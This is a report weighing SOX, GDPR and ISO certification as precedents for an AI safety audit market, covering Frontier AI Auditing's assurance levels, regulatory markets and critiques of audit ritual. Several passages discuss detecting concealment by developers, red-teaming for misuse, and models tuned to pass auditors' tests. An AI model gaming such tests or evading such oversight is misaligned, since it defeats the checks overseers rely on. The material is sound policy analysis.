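# Are SOX, GDPR and ISO certification a good precedent for an AI safety certification market?

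## What certification is, and what it would mean for AI safety

Certification is a third party's written statement, usually valid for a fixed period, that a product, process, person or organisation meets a named standard. The third party is neither the organisation being examined nor its customer. Toy makers, organic farms, testing laboratories and software companies all hold certificates, and a large private industry of auditors, certifiers and consultants makes money from certification.

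Some people in AI policy expect and want a similar industry to grow up around AI safety. A private assessor would charge a fee to check an AI developer, or one of its systems, against a standard, and buyers, insurers, regulators and the public would rely on the result. Supporters point to three precedents: the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX), a US law on financial reporting; the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data; and certification against the standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Critics reply that such regimes mostly produce paperwork, or that AI needs a different kind of oversight. Both sides tend to use "audit", "certification" and "accreditation" interchangeably, although these are different activities carried out by different parties.

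### The vocabulary

A standard is a document that sets out agreed practices or requirements and has been approved by a recognised body. Most standards are voluntary until a law or a contract makes them compulsory. Some cannot support a certificate. ANSI's *It's crystal clear. No certification to ISO 26000 guidance standard* (2010) explains that ISO 26000, on social responsibility, offers guidance and contains no requirements, so an auditor has nothing to check an organisation against. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the work of a group of academics, auditors and companies convened in part by the University of Toronto, warned that most published guidance on ethical AI is also unsuitable for certification and that people were already misusing it.

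Conformity assessment means showing that something meets set requirements. ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO, 2020), the field's official vocabulary, classifies it by who does the assessing. In first-party assessment, a company checks itself, and if it publishes the result, it makes a declaration. In second-party assessment, a customer checks a supplier or hires someone to do it. In third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the supplier and has no interest as a user in what is being assessed. The category depends on whom the assessor works for and who controls the work. An outside consultant who carries out a company's internal audit under the company's control is therefore doing first-party work, just as an employee would be. By the same rule, so is an outside team that tests an AI model on the developer's behalf and under its direction.

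An audit is a systematic examination against stated criteria, and it ends in a report. The criteria must exist before the audit starts, so an audit is narrower than a search for anything that might be wrong. Researchers who probe a model for dangerous abilities are doing what ISO calls testing, which means determining a thing's characteristics by a set procedure. An audit can use their results once somebody has decided what counts as a pass.

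In accounting, attestation is an auditor's formal opinion on a claim made by management, such as the claim that a company's financial controls work. ISO uses the term more broadly, for any issued statement that something meets the requirements set for it, so certification is one kind of attestation. A certifier examines the client against a standard, issues a certificate, checks again at intervals, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate. A certificate does not by itself carry any legal guarantee. It also cannot guarantee complete conformity, because auditors look at samples, as ISO (2011) acknowledged in an earlier edition of its rules for certifiers.

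Accreditation is official recognition that a certifier is competent and impartial. It is voluntary in most countries, according to *What is certification?* (2021), an explainer from IAF, then the world association of accreditors. An unaccredited certifier may still be competent and impartial, but its customers have to check that themselves.

### One certificate, and who pays for it

In January 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it held a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage their work on AI. Although the subject was new, the certificate involved the usual chain of parties.

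The chain starts with the standard-setter. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, and anyone can buy the 51-page document for 225 Swiss francs. According to the 2024 accounts in ISO's *Shaping the future through standards*, royalties and sales brought in about 22 million francs of a total revenue of just under 50 million, and national members' fees brought in slightly more. ISO earns no fees from certificates because it does not certify anyone. It estimates that its central office accounts for only about a fifth of the cost of writing standards, and that the organisations that run the projects or lend their experts bear the rest. A company that wants a say in a standard can therefore contribute staff time, and many of the people with the relevant expertise work for companies that the standard will affect.

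The next party is the accreditor, in this case the ANSI National Accreditation Board, a US body that had accredited Schellman Compliance before Schellman certified Anthropic. The certifier pays for accreditation. *Accreditation costs*, a price guide from the British accreditor UKAS, gives a worked example for a small certifier in a narrow technical field. The application costs £1,796 and the initial assessment about £11,400, followed by three yearly checks at about £10,200 each and a reassessment in the fourth year at about £12,200. The total is roughly £56,000 over the first cycle, before tax. The fees cover "witnessed" assessments, in which someone from UKAS watches the certifier carry out a whole evaluation at a client's site. Accreditors in turn belong to Global Accreditation Cooperation, an international body that replaced two older ones in January 2026. It describes its recognition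 arrangement as a way to get governments and industry across the world to trust and accept certificates (Global Accreditation Cooperation, 2026).

Under the client-pays model, a client pays the certifier that examines it. An earlier edition of ISO's rules for certifiers listed this source of revenue as "a potential threat to impartiality". ACCREDIA (2019), Italy's accreditor, repeated the point in its recommendations on the later edition and singled out certifiers that work for a single client or depend on one important one. A certifier that specialised in frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, would have only a handful of possible clients. The rules also bar certifiers from selling advice on management systems, since they might end up auditing their own work. Clients pay consultants separately for that advice.

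The last party is the relying party, which is anyone who acts on the certificate, such as a corporate customer, an insurer, a government department or a member of the public. Anthropic wrote that it hoped its certificate would reassure its partners and the public. Relying parties have the most reason to want a strict audit, but they normally don't choose or pay the certifier. They can check whether a certificate is valid, but they don't see most of what the audit found, because proprietary information stays confidential between the certifier and its client.

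### Three regimes of different kinds

The US passed SOX in 2002 after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and other companies. It requires larger listed companies to have an outside auditor attest to their internal control over financial reporting, meaning the procedures that keep their accounts accurate. *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026), a fact sheet from the US securities regulator, the SEC, proposes to limit this requirement to about 19 percent of public companies, which account for 93.5 percent of the value of publicly held shares.

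GDPR, in force across the EU since 2018, regulates what organisations may do with personal data, and public authorities can fine those that break the rules. Certification under GDPR is voluntary, and a certificate does not relieve its holder of any legal duty. Most of the industry around GDPR consists of advisers, software and in-house staff.

ISO standards are voluntary, and private bodies certify companies against them. The best known are ISO 9001, on quality management, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security. A company usually seeks a certificate because its customers ask for one, though in some industries a law or contract requires it.

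Comparing AI to one of these regimes is therefore a fairly specific prediction. Someone who expects a "SOX for AI" expects a legislature to require an outside opinion. The GDPR comparison implies legal duties and fines, but leaves developers to decide how to show compliance. If AI safety follows ISO/IEC 27001, the pressure to certify will come from procurement departments, and a developer whose customers don't ask for certification can ignore it. The three can coexist, and in AI they may well.

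### What an AI safety certificate could cover

The phrase "AI safety certificate" doesn't specify what the certifier has examined. It could be any of at least four things, and a good result on one doesn't rule out a bad result on another.

**A company's management system.** A management-system standard governs how an organisation runs its processes but doesn't set a level of safety for what it makes. Anthropic holds this kind of certificate. According to ISO (2015), certification shows that the management system conforms to the requirements, works in practice and can consistently achieve the organisation's "stated policy and objectives", and the organisation sets that policy itself. ISO (2023) presents ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to manage AI risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". An auditor might confirm that a developer assesses risks before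 each release, assigns someone to own them and keeps records, without assessing whether the latest model will help someone make a weapon. This is the only kind of AI certificate with an established supply chain. BSI, a British certifier, reported in March 2026 that three accreditors had approved it to certify against the standard. It also reported that 26 percent of organisations in its research were taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001. However, alignment is much weaker than certification, and BSI has a commercial interest in the standard because it sells the certificates.

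In **product or agent certification**, the certifier examines a particular system in a particular use, such as a program that screens job applicants or an agent that handles refunds. The Schwartz Reisman Institute noted that buyers often mistake a management-system certificate for a product certificate, which matters where a law requires evidence about the specific system. The working group wanted certifiers to develop joint certificates that cover both the organisation and the product. AI products are hard to certify because developers keep updating them, and a certificate describes the version that the certifier examined.

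**A model's measured behaviour.** A certificate could state that a given version of a model scored above or below a threshold on a named test, such as refusing 99 percent of a fixed set of requests for help with cyberattacks. Here, "model" means the trained network without the filters, tools and instructions that turn it into a product. Insurance already has something close to this. The Schwartz Reisman Institute describes how Armilla AI, with the help of large reinsurers, backs warranties on model metrics such as performance, fairness and robustness. Such a claim is precise, and a second laboratory can repeat the test, but it is harder to establish how far the result applies to situations outside the test.

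An auditor can check **a developer's compliance with a safety framework or a statute**. Several frontier developers have published frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, that commit them to certain tests and safeguards as their models grow more capable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes audits of both a developer's systems and its practices, at four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks and relies on access to the model through its programming interface, plus a limited amount of non-public information. The next level takes months at least and includes partial access to the system's internals, interviews with staff, and unredacted safety cases, which are the developer's structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Where the criteria come from the developer's own framework, a clean report means that the company kept its commitments,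 which is easy to do if they are lax.

### Two meanings of "good precedent"

Calling SOX or ISO a good precedent for AI can mean that a market for audits would form, with firms selling them and developers buying them once a standard exists and somebody insists on it. It can also mean that developers under such a regime would cause fewer or smaller accidents than they otherwise would. Researchers can check the first claim by counting certificates, fees and accredited firms. To check the second, they need to know what would have happened without the audits, which is much harder to find out, partly because careful companies may be the most likely to seek certificates.

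Demand for certificates is what creates a certification market. The Schwartz Reisman Institute says that certifiers and developers invest only when they see enough demand to expect a return, and it urges governments to create that demand through regulation and public purchasing. It treats what certification should achieve as a separate question, which it thinks governments have to settle because early AI management standards left the core meaning of "responsible" development open. A procurement rule requiring certified suppliers would start the market even if nobody had decided what the certificate was for.

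A company that needs a certificate to win a contract has reason to get it as cheaply and with as little disruption as possible. If those relying on the certificate cannot tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, thorough auditors have trouble charging more. The result can be symbolic compliance, in which organisations adopt the visible forms a rule requires without changing the conduct it was meant to change. Even a strict and honest audit does little if the standard barely addresses the danger. A customer that insists on a certificate is also mostly protecting itself, so it may care much more about leaks of its own data than about harm the same model could do to third parties.

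US accounting firms were lobbying in September 2026 to protect more than $400 million in fees that the SEC's proposal could cost them, according to *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026), which relayed the figure from the *Financial Times*. The fees show that the law created a market, but they could be just as large whether the audits caught nearly every weak control or missed most of them. The case for or against keeping the rule therefore has to rest on other evidence.

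Slow growth in the market also doesn't prove that outside checks fail. CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), which draws on interviews by a British government unit with experts in fields from medical devices to nuclear safety, found that certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature, after principles, standards and methods of assessment. It also observed that accidents are extremely rare in aerospace and nuclear power, where safety concerns led governments to impose rules. Certification in those fields developed to show compliance with rules that were already law, unlike a voluntary certificate that a company buys to impress its customers.

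## The case that past compliance markets are a good precedent

The people with the most detailed plans for an AI audit market think the arrangements used in finance, information security and product testing could work for AI. In those fields, governments and large buyers had private experts inspect things the public couldn't, and in the better cases they also supervised the inspectors. The planners expect little from voluntary certificates alone, but they disagree about how much power the private experts should have and who should create the demand for them.

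### From hidden safety to paid inspectors

An insurer or government department that wants to know whether a developer's safeguards work can read the company's reports and try its products. But the most useful evidence, such as a list of failed tests or a description of how someone got around a filter, is usually confidential. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that more openness can't fully solve this, because publishing such details would help attackers and most readers couldn't interpret them. An auditor can study the material under a confidentiality agreement and publish only a conclusion, as a financial auditor does with a company's books.

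When buyers can't tell careful developers from careless ones, the careless ones have an advantage because they can make the same safety claims at lower cost. Economists call this adverse selection. An audit that buyers trust would let careful developers show that they are careful and win contracts as a result.

A legislature, an insurer or a large customer then has to ask for the proof. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, give the example of the US military, whose annual budget of $916 billion lets it dictate how suppliers design, test and secure their products. Walmart and Apple similarly set requirements for labour conditions and product quality in their supply chains. Suppliers can refuse these terms, but they lose the customer if they do.

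Demand of this kind would fund staff and research that AI safety lacks. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI, mostly at non-profits and government institutes. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, cite an estimate that safety accounts for two percent of AI research. They doubt that governments can close the gap by hiring, because public agencies rarely take the financial risks of inventing new technology. If developers had to buy oversight, engineers could leave AI companies to found testing firms, and investors could back several competing methods.

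Companies buying audits also have reason to choose cheap and lenient auditors, so the argument depends on having an overseer. A public body, or a private one with public authority, would inspect the auditors' work and bar those who did it badly from practising. Auditors would still compete, but they would have to meet a minimum standard. Hadfield and Clark add that this might be easier than regulating AI directly, since officials could watch five or ten private firms instead of a thousand AI companies.

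The case for safety therefore rests on an institution that a government has to create, fund and protect from the industry.

### Graded audits of whole companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* follows financial audit most closely. Its auditors would check a developer's safety and security claims and compare the developer's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

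Auditors would examine the company as a whole, because an accurate finding about one product can mislead. An auditor might correctly conclude that a public chatbot has strong safeguards while the developer's own staff use a more capable version with fewer of them. Thieves who copied the model could also run it without the safeguards the auditor tested. Because developers keep updating their products, each conclusion under the proposal would apply only to stated conditions, such as a particular model version and safety configuration, and would lapse when those change.

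The four levels of assurance indicate how much an audit could have missed. The costs and dates below are rough estimates from January 2026, and those for the top two levels assumed heavy investment soon afterwards.

| Level | What auditors could detect | What they could still miss | Estimated cost | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
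| 2, moderate | Sloppy safety work; selective reporting of test results; policies that staff don't follow | Problems outside the areas sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion between several parties; compromised monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

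Accountants already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. At the proposal's third level, auditors could examine any system or decision, including the model's internal workings and training data. They would also reconcile records of computing use to see whether the company had trained a model it hadn't disclosed. The fourth and highest level adds unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs, several audit teams working separately, and rewards for whistleblowers. This level has no equivalent in accounting. The proposal takes it from arms control inspections, where each side assumes that the other will cheat if it can.

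Developers would worry about leaks. Companies negotiating a merger face the same problem and often solve it with "clean teams", who may see confidential files but take no part in commercial decisions that the files could influence. Auditors could also work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried using secure hardware to protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

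The proposal recommends the first level for all frontier AI and, in the near term, the second level for the most advanced developers. Second-level auditors still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so their audits could catch a careless developer but would often miss a dishonest one. Dishonesty was the problem at Enron and at Wirecard, the German payments company, and the proposal cites both audit failures as warnings.

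Its overseer would be a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of US listed companies. A government would have final approval of the standards. The body could fine auditors, revoke their accreditation, or ask a second auditor with the same access to repeat the work. It would pay more than government salaries because it would compete for staff with the industry it oversees. To make capture harder, it would have several sources of funding, take many board members from outside AI and auditing, and perhaps let more than one government appoint and remove them.

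The design also draws on other industries. Penetration testers, hired by companies to break into their computer systems, look for weaknesses that are not on any checklist, and AI auditors would do the same. Underwriters Laboratories, the US product tester, shows that manufacturers will pay for certification when customers avoid goods without it. The design also borrows incident reporting and several layers of checks from aviation.

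*Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges defects in these models. Financial auditors have failed badly when a few large clients supplied most of their revenue. Even after Sarbanes-Oxley, conflicts of interest persisted, auditors could follow procedure and miss the larger problem, and the public still believed that a clean audit ruled out fraud. Independence rules elsewhere often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of the firm's fees, and an auditor of frontier developers might struggle to stay below that. The proposal calls for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors but doesn't choose one.

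It also concedes that these audits have no agreed detailed criteria and that customer pressure has limits. Safe Superintelligence Inc., for example, doesn't prioritise selling to businesses, so corporate purchasing departments have little influence over it. The proposal would therefore add audits to government purchasing rules, and it leaves open the possibility of a wider legal requirement.

### Private regulators under government licence

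*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed that private firms write the technical rules as well as check compliance with them. Clark and Hadfield first circulated the idea in December 2019 and revised it in the 2026 article.

Hadfield and Clark see two deficits in current AI governance. The technical deficit is that legislatures can't turn broad aims into technical requirements fast enough. The democratic deficit is that when legislatures leave this job to industry standards bodies, people whom voters can't remove end up making political choices. Hadfield and Clark argue that ISO and similar bodies grew out of efforts to agree on things like screw threads. Engineers could also settle the details of steamboat boiler safety among themselves, because everybody agreed that boilers shouldn't explode. Deciding when an algorithm discriminates unfairly is a different sort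 of question. They also object that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the technical detail to each business. Two of the leading advocates of a compliance market therefore reject ISO certification, one of its three usual precedents, at least as a way to set the rules.

In their scheme, a government defines the outcome it wants and licenses several private regulators that can show they achieve it. Every AI company in the field must buy regulation from one of them, but can choose which one and switch later. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency. The government keeps measuring their results and can suspend or revoke a licence, which is meant to stop them from competing on leniency.

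Their fullest example concerns biological weapons. A government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed "red-teaming" firm, which attacks a model to find out how people could misuse it. An expert panel would decide whether each applicant's methods justify high confidence that terrorists couldn't use the model to help make listed toxins. The panel would start with broad judgements and add specific measures as it learned more. Firms could invent any tests they liked, including AI systems that search for successful attacks, as long as the panel remained satisfied.

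With self-driving cars, officials can count crashes and see which private regulator's clients have too many. They can't rely on a count of bioterror attacks, because even one attack would be unacceptable. The panel has to judge the quality of the testing instead, which takes much of the expertise that government lacked, and the scheme was proposed because of that lack. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still have to recruit technical staff, though perhaps fewer than they would need to regulate developers directly.

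Clark and Hadfield found their most encouraging precedent in medical devices. Regulators from several countries tried for 18 years to agree on a uniform system and failed. Their successors set up a programme in which a manufacturer hires one private auditor, and Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States all accept the report. Officials accompany the auditors on some visits to check their work. Participation grew from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, with 14 auditing organisations fully recognised or on probation. A similar system for AI could let a company satisfy several countries through one private regulator, even if those countries never agreed on a common law.

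Those figures are good evidence that such a market can form quickly. They don't show whether the devices became safer, and Clark and Hadfield wrote that it was too early to assess the programme's efficacy. The audits also cover quality management, so they are closer to an ISO certificate than to the measured outcomes the proposal would require.

The regulation of English legal services is closer to the proposed structure. Under a 2007 law, the Legal Services Board approves the bodies that regulate lawyers and can seek to cancel their approval. There were nine such bodies when Clark and Hadfield wrote. Lawyers pay their regulator, and the board has authority over the fees. However, some of the first regulators came out of the profession's old self-governing organisations, so the scheme didn't begin with new firms competing for business.

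Clark and Hadfield based their warnings on two failures. US financial rules had long relied on private credit rating agencies' grades for bonds. In the 1970s the agencies stopped charging investors and began charging the companies whose bonds they rated, which needed good ratings to sell to banks and pension funds. The government neither supervised the approved agencies closely nor let investors sue them over bad ratings. Enron's debt kept a high rating almost until its bankruptcy, and in 2008 whole classes of mortgage securities fell abruptly from the top grade to junk. By then so many rules referred to the ratings that the government couldn't credibly threaten to withdraw an agency's approval. Clark and Hadfield concluded that private regulators need real competition and a well-funded overseer that can do without any one regulator.

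The other failure was the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of its certification work to staff whom Boeing managed. In 2015, government investigators had reported that one inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people doing such work at manufacturers and reviewed only nine of them in a year. Certification by an independent firm would have removed the conflict between an employee's safety duties and a manager's orders, but someone would still have had to pay for enough inspectors.

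The number of developers may be a harder problem. Hadfield and Clark concede that if only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, a competitive market of regulators will be difficult to sustain. Each regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing some to a rival with better methods. Frontier AI has nearly that few developers. The idea has nonetheless reached legislators. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* recounts how a non-profit called Fathom turned a related proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball into model legislation for independent verification organizations, or IVOs, which a state would license to certify AI developers.

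### Insurers, buyers and investors

Moreira Tomei and colleagues propose a smaller role for the state. They want to strengthen four pressures that companies already face, from insurance, auditing, procurement and investor due diligence. A developer would disclose standard information about its models and practices, and an auditor would verify it. Insurers could then use it to set premiums, customers to set minimum requirements, and investors to compare firms.

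They express the value of an uncertain AI project as RAV = E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is its standard deviation, and λ is the decision-maker's aversion to risk. Suppose a bank with a λ of 0.5 expects an AI system to earn $10 million, with a standard deviation of $8 million. The project is worth $6 million to the bank. If a trustworthy audit gave the bank grounds to lower its estimate of the standard deviation to $4 million, the value would rise to $8 million. This gives the bank a reason to want the audit and the developer a reason to pay for it.

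A bank normally leaves harm to others out of its expected return. If the same model helped a stranger attack a hospital, the bank would count the loss only if someone could hold it responsible. Moreira Tomei and colleagues acknowledge this omission. Liability and insurance could partly correct it by turning harm to others into a cost for the company.

A second formula, λ(I) = λ₀e^(sI), describes how investors' aversion to risk, λ, changes with the amount of missing information, I. λ₀ is the aversion of a fully informed investor. If s is positive, secrecy makes investors nervous, and a developer can attract money by disclosing more. If s is negative, secrecy makes them overconfident, so developers have little reason to volunteer information that would make them less willing to invest. Moreira Tomei and colleagues think that aversion to risk is low during periods of AI hype, which suggests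 that investors will press least for audits when they are investing heavily.

Moreira Tomei and colleagues' best precedent for insurance is cybersecurity, where insurers charge less to companies with good defences and may refuse those with poor ones. Owners of commercial property have likewise replaced roofs to keep their premiums down. They admit that AI is harder to insure, because insurers can't easily inspect how a model works and courts haven't settled who is liable. Many businesses also depend on the same few models, so one fault could produce claims from all of them at once. Moreira Tomei and colleagues also note that strict military procurement requirements can shut out suppliers who can't afford to comply.

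Some of Moreira Tomei and colleagues' other cases show markets reacting late. Zoom brought in outside security firms after its surge in users during the pandemic drew attention to its weaknesses. Investors pressed BP to disclose more about its risks after the Deepwater Horizon disaster had spilled about 4.9 million barrels of oil and the company had lost 55 percent of its market value. Ordinary due diligence hadn't prevented the spill. Moreira Tomei and colleagues present their four mechanisms as an addition to regulation, and don't claim that market forces alone can protect society.

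### Supporters with a stake in the market

Some of the people making this case would earn money from an AI safety certification market. In *Schellman CEO*, a *Fortune* opinion piece, Desai (2026) criticised a White House accord that called for outside assessment of AI developers but didn't define who was qualified to do it. Desai runs Schellman, the firm that certified Anthropic, and *Fortune* disclosed that it sells the services under discussion. She argued that the assurance profession had spent decades developing rules on competence and independence in finance, cybersecurity and privacy, and that AI needs the same. Minimum qualifications and accreditation would suit a firm that already has them. But she also made points that don't favour assurance firms, writing that a firm which helped design a developer's controls shouldn't be trusted automatically to assess them, and that assurance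 professionals don't necessarily have the technical knowledge to judge a model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* lists contributors from UL Solutions, which tests and certifies products, from the AI Underwriting Company, and from organisations that already evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research. Contributors didn't necessarily endorse every claim. Clark works at Anthropic. Under regulatory markets, Anthropic would have to buy oversight but could choose the supplier.

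These people know how audits work and what clients will pay for, so their account of how a market could form deserves weight. They offer less evidence that audits reduce harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites British and American testers who found safety problems that developers fixed before release, but those testers worked for governments. It also cites research from several industries in which outside audits made companies' claims more credible to readers, but this doesn't show that the audits made the claims true.

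## The case that they are a poor or wrong precedent

Critics doubt that an AI audit industry would make AI safer or be worth its cost, or they want governments to build something stronger. Few doubt that such an industry could form. Critics often disagree with one another. A trade association that calls AI audits premature is unlikely to want a regulator that can stop a product launch, and some academics who fear that audits will be ineffective want many more of them.

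### Audits can turn into ritual

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Audit Society* (1997). Since the 1980s, auditing in Britain had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management, although nobody could say very precisely what it achieved. Power wanted to explain why it had spread, and why the usual response to a public audit failure was to demand more auditing.

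Power began with the difficulty of telling a good audit from a bad one. A company that gets a clean report and stays solvent may have had a diligent auditor, or it may have been sound all along. If it collapses, the auditor can say that the public expected too much of the audit. In his account, audits mainly provide comfort to people who can't check for themselves.

Auditors of a large organisation can't inspect everything it does, so they inspect its systems of control. They check whether a procedure exists and whether the records show that staff followed it. The organisation must therefore produce things an auditor can check, such as targets, logs and signed forms. Power described two ways this can go wrong. In "decoupling", an organisation sets up an office to deal with the auditors while everyone else works as before. In "colonisation", staff reorganise their work around whatever the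 auditors count. Power criticised this style of checking but didn't argue that organisations should go unchecked.

Both could happen at an AI developer. Suppose a standard requires a risk committee to meet before each release. An auditor can confirm from the minutes that it met and that somebody senior signed the form, but not whether it would ever stop a release the company badly wanted. If engineers tuned each model to pass the auditor's usual tests, the scores would improve but would no longer be good evidence about the model. Even a sound report can reassure customers too much. Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, warns that they may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system.

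In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues compared audits in finance, environmental protection and health to draw lessons for auditing algorithms. They found that the institutions behind these audits vary a great deal. They concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make developers accountable, and that much depends on how a legislature designs the system around them.

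For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Joy Buolamwini catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations working in AI auditing, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten. They found that AI auditing was so poorly defined that outsiders could hardly verify a company's claim to have passed an audit, and that such claims might make harm worse. They also used "third-party" more strictly than ISO does, reserving it for auditors who have no contract with the company they examine. By that definition, a certifier that a developer hires and pays is a second party, however independent its staff are.

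Outsiders have found real problems without a contract or a client to define what they examined. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI auditing, recounts how Twitter users noticed in 2020 that the company's image-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, which Twitter later confirmed. This method works badly for frontier AI, though, because the public can't see a developer's internal models or failed safety tests.

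Costanza-Chock and colleagues therefore wanted the law to require independent audits against clear standards. They also wanted auditors to disclose their main findings, involve the people a system might harm, and perhaps be accredited. Much of this resembles what the planners of an AI audit market propose.

More recently, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, thinks that rules on independence can become part of the ritual. He examines the conditions that the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI, sets for independent evaluations, and objects that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could also meet every condition and still soften a report for fear that the developer won't invite it back. Bak-Coleman illustrates this with an invented company and evaluator, so he identifies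 gaps in the rules but doesn't show that anyone has exploited them.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would partly protect evaluators' independence. Evaluators would keep full editorial control and couldn't accept payment that depended on their findings. Developers would admit several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements, which would make it harder for one friendly evaluator's findings to go unchallenged. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to handle accreditation and funding, because developers currently choose any outside assessors themselves.

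These reforms could make findings more honest, but a developer could still ignore them. Miranda Bogen, who runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, said outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" and pointed to the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

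The auditors Power described checked paperwork partly because they had no direct way to measure good teaching or good medicine. An AI auditor can run the model and see what it does, which gives supporters one good reason to think AI could avoid the same problem, provided the tests work.

### The tests and the profession are not ready

In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations opposed AB 1405, a state bill on AI auditors. They wrote that auditors should be not only independent but also credentialed, bound by common standards, required to keep trade secrets and subject to legal consequences for misconduct. They called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" by those criteria, and said it had no standard procedures, no rules of professional conduct and too few resources to audit complex systems.

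The associations gain from delay because they represent companies that would have to be audited. Their argument seems to have worked. According to the California Assembly committee, the state had enacted no requirement for independent AI audits by July 2026, although earlier drafts of two bills that became law in 2025 had contained one. The committee offered the associations' letter as a possible explanation.

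Groups with no such interest describe similar gaps. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, reports that assurance firms struggle to find skilled staff and to keep pace with the technology. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) reports that few resources for evaluating AI cover both how a team built a system and what the system does, and that few come with evidence that they work in practice.

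Money and time can solve a shortage of auditors, but they may not solve the problem of measurement. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that, despite years of research, assessors still have great trouble building evaluations that reliably measure what they want to know. They also can't easily predict how people will use or misuse a system, and experts disagree about which risks matter most.

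Each of these difficulties affects a different part of a certificate. Suppose an auditor finds that a model refuses 99 of 100 requests for help with a cyberattack. If the requests were unlike those a skilled attacker would make, the score doesn't measure the danger. If a customer later connects the model to a company's internal network, the auditor may have tested it in the wrong setting. And if experts can't agree whether cyberattacks, discrimination or loss of human control should come first, the auditor has no settled list of things to test. Financial auditors also face disputes about valuation, but they can start from an agreed set of accounting rules.

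Legislators can demand audits before these questions are answered. An Illinois bill that passed the legislature in May 2026 requires auditors of large frontier developers to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase refers to a body of written rules in accounting, but if the trade associations are right, each auditor of an AI developer would have to decide what it meant.

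The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the same criticism of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal AI framework. The blueprint lists duties, including third-party audits and evaluations for severe risks, but doesn't spell out the groundwork they rely on. The duties would have to be introduced in sequence.

Bad audits could also cause harm. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed assessment system could overlook the most consequential risks, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An audit could protect a company under a proposed amendment to California's SB 813, which would let a developer sued over harm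 from its model present the audit in court as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. Developers would then have a reason to pay for a weak audit even if it found nothing useful.

Supporters answer that somebody has to build the missing profession, and that a law is a good way to start. In their letter, the trade associations asked for rules on who may audit, what standards auditors apply and how the state holds auditors to account, and the committee read this as a request for a framework. SB 813 would create a commission to write such standards in two tiers: minimum standards for complying with state law, and advanced standards for systems that go well beyond it. The commission would also draw up procedures for suspending auditors who misrepresent their findings or hide conflicts of interest.

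The Chamber of Commerce opposed that bill too unless legislators amended it. It objected that seven commissioners couldn't have the expertise to set standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, whereas established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years. The Chamber's two positions are consistent, since it would rather leave standards to those bodies, but developers would go without mandatory audits until the bodies finished their work.

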